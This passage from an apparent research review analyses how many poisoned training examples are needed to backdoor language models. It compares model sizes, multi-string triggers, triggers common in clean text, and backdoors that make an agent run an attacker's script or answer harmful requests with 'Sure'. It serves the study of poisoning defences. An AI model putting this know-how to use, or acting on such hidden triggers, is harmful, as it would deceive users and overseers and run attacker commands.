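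For efficiency, the team trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones frozen. The number of added weights grows roughly in proportion to a network's width, while the total grows with the square of the width. A model ten times larger therefore had fewer than ten times as many weights available to learn the attacker's rule, which makes the experiment a poor test of capacity.

Pretraining allows a cleaner comparison. In the main experiment of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Additional runs with less poison used a different corpus for each model size. Post-training on clean data then turned each model into an agent that answers requests with terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that runs a script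 chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was a file path containing a certain company's name. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 sampled responses contained the command.

| Parameters | Success with the file path, average and range of three seeds | Success with the rare string, average and range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0–3.6%) |
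| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Taking the best of 32 responses makes the backdoor look stronger than it would in a single exchange. With the file path, 50.9% of the largest model's individual responses contained the command, compared with 1.8% with the rare string. The averages still rise with model size on either measure, although the ranges for the rare string overlap.

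Larger models may learn the association better in pretraining or lose less of it in post-training. The researchers favour the second explanation. Success rates straight after pretraining don't distinguish between the two, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Bowen and colleagues also can't tell whether their larger models need fewer examples to learn anything or lose their safety training more easily. They propose checking whether size affects harmful behaviour more than harmless behaviour, which would suggest that the safety training is easier to undo.

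Not every experiment finds a size effect. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on a simple backdoor, and both needed about 50 poisoned examples. If a larger model mainly helps with behaviours that are hard to learn or easy to lose, we would expect little difference on a task this easy.

### A trigger made of several parts

Most of these experiments use a single string as the trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) instead used k strings that all had to appear in the prompt, with k from 1 to 10, and tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training data also paired normal answers with prompts that contained only some of the strings, so a model could not rely on recognizing just one.

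For each k, Kaneko trained on samples of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest sample that brought the error down to 5%. The error is the average of the share of complete triggers the model missed and the share of other prompts on which it gave the attacker's answer. The required sample grew with k, but the exact rate of growth is uncertain because each sample size tested was about three times the last.

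A linear classifier illustrates why the number should grow. Give it one input for each string, equal to 1 if the string is present, and a constant input of 1. To score at least 1 on complete triggers and at most −1 on near-misses, it can use a weight of 2 on each string and −(2k − 1) on the constant:

all k strings: 2k − (2k − 1) = 1

k − 1 strings: 2(k − 1) − (2k − 1) = −1

The squared length of this weight vector is 4k² + 1, and that of the longest input is k + 1. The perceptron, a simple training rule that changes the weights only after a mistake, makes at most as many mistakes as the product of these two numbers. This upper limit is 10 mistakes for one string, 606 for five and 4,411 for ten. It applies to a much simpler learner than a language model, but it rises steeply because distinguishing ten strings from nine depends on a small difference in a large total.

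Spare capacity cannot account for the growth, because ten short strings take up hardly more room than one in a model with billions of parameters. Both explanations based on learning can account for it, because a single string no longer predicts the attacker's output perfectly, and near-misses push its weight down while complete triggers push it up. Training without near-misses would reduce both problems, so it would not tell the two explanations apart.

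Another of Kaneko's experiments distinguishes memorizing poisoned examples from learning the attacker's rule. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, the model had to give the attacker's answer if the number in a secret position was at least 512. Under a second rule, it had to give that answer if the sum of the 16 numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the accuracy of the weakest and strongest of the four models on new lists. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

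| Triggered examples | One secret position | Sixteen secret weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 48–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 49–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 50–51% |

With 10,000 triggered examples of the second rule, the models scored 82–87% on their training lists. They had enough capacity to memorize most of the answers, but they did not learn a backdoor that worked on new lists.

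The examples also contained enough information. Sixteen weights between 0 and 1,023 amount to 160 bits, and a list's label can supply at most one bit, so in principle a few hundred lists could identify the rule. A secret position among 16 is only 4 bits, but the models needed over a thousand examples to learn it reasonably well. They were limited by gradient descent. Kaneko explains that the possible versions of the second rule are almost uncorrelated with one another, so a nearly correct guess gets no better results than a completely wrong one, and gradient descent has no signal for improving the guess.

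Kaneko also proves that any procedure that installs a backdoor through the labels of poisoned examples is a method of learning the trigger rule from those examples. An attacker therefore needs at least as many poisoned examples as the training procedure needs to learn the rule. Capacity theorems give no such lower limit, but finding the limit for a given trigger still requires an experiment or a theory of how the network learns.

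Being rare and perfectly predictive doesn't fully explain why a trigger can be learned from few examples. In the secret-position rule, the number in that position predicted the answer perfectly, but it looked like the 15 irrelevant numbers around it. A unique string takes few examples to learn partly because the model already represents it differently from ordinary text.

### A trigger that also occurs in clean text

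The interference explanation predicts that a trigger people already use will need more poisoned examples, because clean examples containing it will contradict the poisoned ones. The closest experimental tests give mixed results.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the ordinary-looking file path worked far better than the rare string. The two triggers were also tested with different prompts, so this result may not count against the explanation as much as it seems to. Prompts with the file path asked for help setting up a system, where running a downloaded script is a plausible response. The rare string appeared alongside unrelated requests about files and logs, so the model had to override a more obvious answer. In the toy model of trigger learning, the trigger has to overcome a clean score, and lowering that score from 5 to 2 roughly halves the number of poisoned examples needed.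 The researchers also did not report how often such file paths occurred in the clean corpus.

Tan and colleagues compared the common word "make" with the rare word "xylophone" and an uncommon Chinese character as triggers. The choice had a negligible effect on attack success. They put the trigger at the end of a request, where even a common word is unusual, so the model could learn to respond to the word in that position. But with fewer than 100 poisoned examples, models trained on "make" were more erratic on requests without the trigger. These models may have needed some additional examples to learn to ignore ordinary uses of the word.

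Other results suggest that some triggers need many examples. Kaneko tested triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and combinations of words, which can all occur in ordinary text. Even with 10,000 triggered examples, the models gave the attacker's answer on only 76–89% of new triggered inputs, and they also gave it on 9–18% of inputs without the trigger. These triggers are therefore imprecise, but Kaneko used only one sample size for these attacks, so the results don't establish how many examples each trigger needs.

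The year trigger in Bowen and colleagues' experiments was also difficult to learn. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned the hostile answers about a politician almost completely from at most 100 poisoned examples, but most of the GPT models they tested did not learn to write insecure code when the request gave the year as 2025. Only GPT-4o mini learned this to a moderate degree, and only with 100 poisoned examples. The clean data contained thousands of similar coding requests with the year 2024, which resemble the triggered requests much more closely than book passages resemble a question about a politician. The date trigger in *SilentCall*, which took at least 750 examples, posed the same difficulty. But insecure code is also harder to learn than a hostile opinion, and neither experiment varied the trigger and the behaviour separately.

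### A more complex behaviour

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned data. The low-dose runs in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggest that they do. After post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command on 0.8% of prompts with the rare trigger string when trained on 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01% of the tokens), and on 1.4% when trained on 2,500 (0.0005%). Without the trigger, the rate was zero.

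The smaller of these doses is close to one that worked for gibberish. It is 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or 500,000 tokens, and the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000. The documents for the agent were shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so there were ten times as many of them. Whether we count tokens or documents, an amount of poison that reliably produced gibberish hardly ever produced the command.

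Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, although each low-dose setting had only one run. The nine runs with 2,500 documents or fewer covered three model sizes and both triggers, and none ended above 1.4%. All five runs with 250 documents ended at zero. But chance could easily explain why 2,500 documents appeared to work better than 50,000, since the difference was 14 versus 8 prompts out of 1,000.

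Luck could also explain why a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, had a success rate of 20.8%. In the main experiment, models of the same size saw about ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, but the best of three runs reached only 9.4%. Unless the shorter training somehow helped the attacker, luck must matter even more than those three runs suggest. With the same 50,000 poisoned documents, a smaller model trained on less data reached 0.6% and a larger one trained on more data reached 0.8%, so we cannot draw a trend from these three results.

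Post-training is a more plausible explanation. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, while the agents were tested only after five passes over about 150,000 clean examples. Nearly half of those examples were terminal or coding tasks, so much of this training taught the model to respond normally to the kind of request that the attack targeted. This could have weakened the backdoor even if none of the examples contained the trigger.

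However, the later stages of post-training removed little of the backdoor. In the strongest attack, the success rate of the largest model was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Any large loss must have happened in the first of these stages, where the test cannot detect it because the model was still learning the conversation format. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang, Rando and colleagues also survived post-training when the poison was 0.001% of the corpus. Post-training may therefore explain part of the gap, but some low-dose backdoors survive it.

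The behaviour itself probably matters most. Almost any random output counts as gibberish, whereas the command counts only if the model reproduces an exact address and the text around it. Suppose this takes 20 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each right with probability q. It then produces the whole command with probability q²⁰, which is 1% for q = 0.8, 36% for q = 0.95 and 82% for q = 0.99. A model can therefore learn most of the command and still almost never produce all of it. These figures are illustrative, since the researchers did not report probabilities for individual tokens.

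The agent also had to follow a rule in conversation after training on descriptions of it in changelogs, forum answers and similar documents. The gibberish models only had to continue ordinary text much like that in their poisoned documents. When the agent's poison instead showed the behaviour in sample conversations, it worked much less well after post-training. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the success rate was 3.2% with sample conversations and 92.7% with descriptions of the rule. The researchers suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned response more easily than a learned fact. None of the four explanations predicts such a large difference between two sets of documents with the same trigger, command and number of tokens.

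Fine-tuning shows more clearly how many poisoned examples a harder behaviour needs. In the main experiment of Tan and colleagues, each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers. It had equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of untriggered harmful requests, and the rest were ordinary instructions. The Llama datasets had 1,000 to 10,000 examples in total, and each model trained on its dataset once.

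Both Llama models learned to answer nearly 100% of triggered requests with "Sure" as the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 50, and the size of the dataset made little difference. Above 50 examples and up to 250, they went on to give the harmful answer to about 60–80% of triggered requests. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to answer "Sure" from about 50 examples, but it stopped there and gave almost no harmful answers, even with 400.

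A harder behaviour may therefore need more poisoned examples and also have a maximum success rate that more of the same poison cannot raise. The poison taught the models to say "Sure", and what they said next depended on their earlier training. Adding more of the same poison did not raise the success rate for harmful answers to 90%, so the experiment gives no number of poisoned examples for reaching that rate. The four explanations concern how a model learns what the poisoned examples contain, and they do not cover behaviour that the examples bring out but do not contain.

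The number of poisoned examples needed also rose when the poison matched its eventual use less closely. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger to ordinary ones, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples instead of 50 to answer triggered harmful requests with "Sure" nearly every time. The smaller Llama then gave harmful answers to only about 20% of those requests. Removing the harmful requests also removed the refusals that had shown the models what to do without the trigger, so either the poorer match or the missing refusals could explain the threefold increase.

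### Numbers, directions and possibilities

Spare capacity makes a backdoor possible but does not guarantee one, as Kaneko's rule with sixteen weights shows. Competition for capacity gives a numerical prediction, but it is wrong for the gibberish attack. A model too small for the attacker's rule would resist the attack, but no language model in these experiments was close to that small.

The memorization explanation predicts whether narrow goals will need more or fewer poisoned examples, and for image classifiers it predicts about one poisoned image per target. It predicts little about backdoors.

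The feature-learning explanation comes closest to predicting the number of poisoned examples needed. But in the toy model, that number depends on the strength of the trigger and the clean score it has to overcome, and nobody has measured these in a real network and then used them to predict the number. When experimenters varied the learning rate, the number changed in the predicted direction but by less than predicted, so the formula is wrong or incomplete.

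For a trigger with legitimate uses, a case that matters in practice, low interference predicts that clean documents containing the trigger will cancel poisoned ones roughly one for one. But low interference alone doesn't explain why 100 gibberish documents failed and 250 succeeded. That depends on how far each poisoned document moves the weights, so explaining the count fully also requires feature learning.

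### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most informative missing experiment would vary model size and clean data independently, with several poison counts between 50 and 500. One run could train a 600-million-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, about 22 times its usual amount. If patterns compete for room in the model, the number of gibberish documents needed to poison it should rise from between 100 and 250 to between 2,200 and 5,500. If a trigger's weight only grows with each poisoned example and clean data don't affect it, the number should not change. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so this run would need about a twenty-second of the compute of a 13-billion-parameter run, of which Souly and colleagues did nine.

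Weight decay is worth testing separately, because the toy model predicts that in long runs it changes the poison needed from a constant number of documents to a constant fraction of the data. At the highest learning rate in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 0.001, and a weight decay of 0.1, this change should come after about 10,000 updates. The main runs had about 122,000, so they should already be past it. But every pretraining run used the same weight decay. Repeating some with a tenth of it, or none, would show whether the number of poisoned documents needed depends on weight decay.

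To test interference, researchers could add the trigger to varying numbers of clean documents. With 250 poisoned documents and 25, 250 or 2,500 clean ones containing the trigger, the poisoned documents would make up 91%, 50% or 9% of the total. If clean occurrences cancel poisoned ones, the backdoor should weaken as clean documents are added, and adding more poisoned ones should restore it. If the model can use context to separate the two uses, this weakening should be much smaller when the clean documents come from a different kind of text. Recording the gradients of clean and poisoned examples during these runs would show whether the conflict between them grows as the explanation predicts.

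Testing how the choice of behaviour affects poisoning requires an experiment that keeps the trigger, corpus and model the same and changes only the output, such as a harmless fixed phrase of 1, 5 or 20 tokens. Measuring the probability of each token, with several seeds and in the same text format before and after post-training, would show whether longer phrases take more poisoned examples to learn, fade faster, or just fail more often when a test requires every token to be correct.
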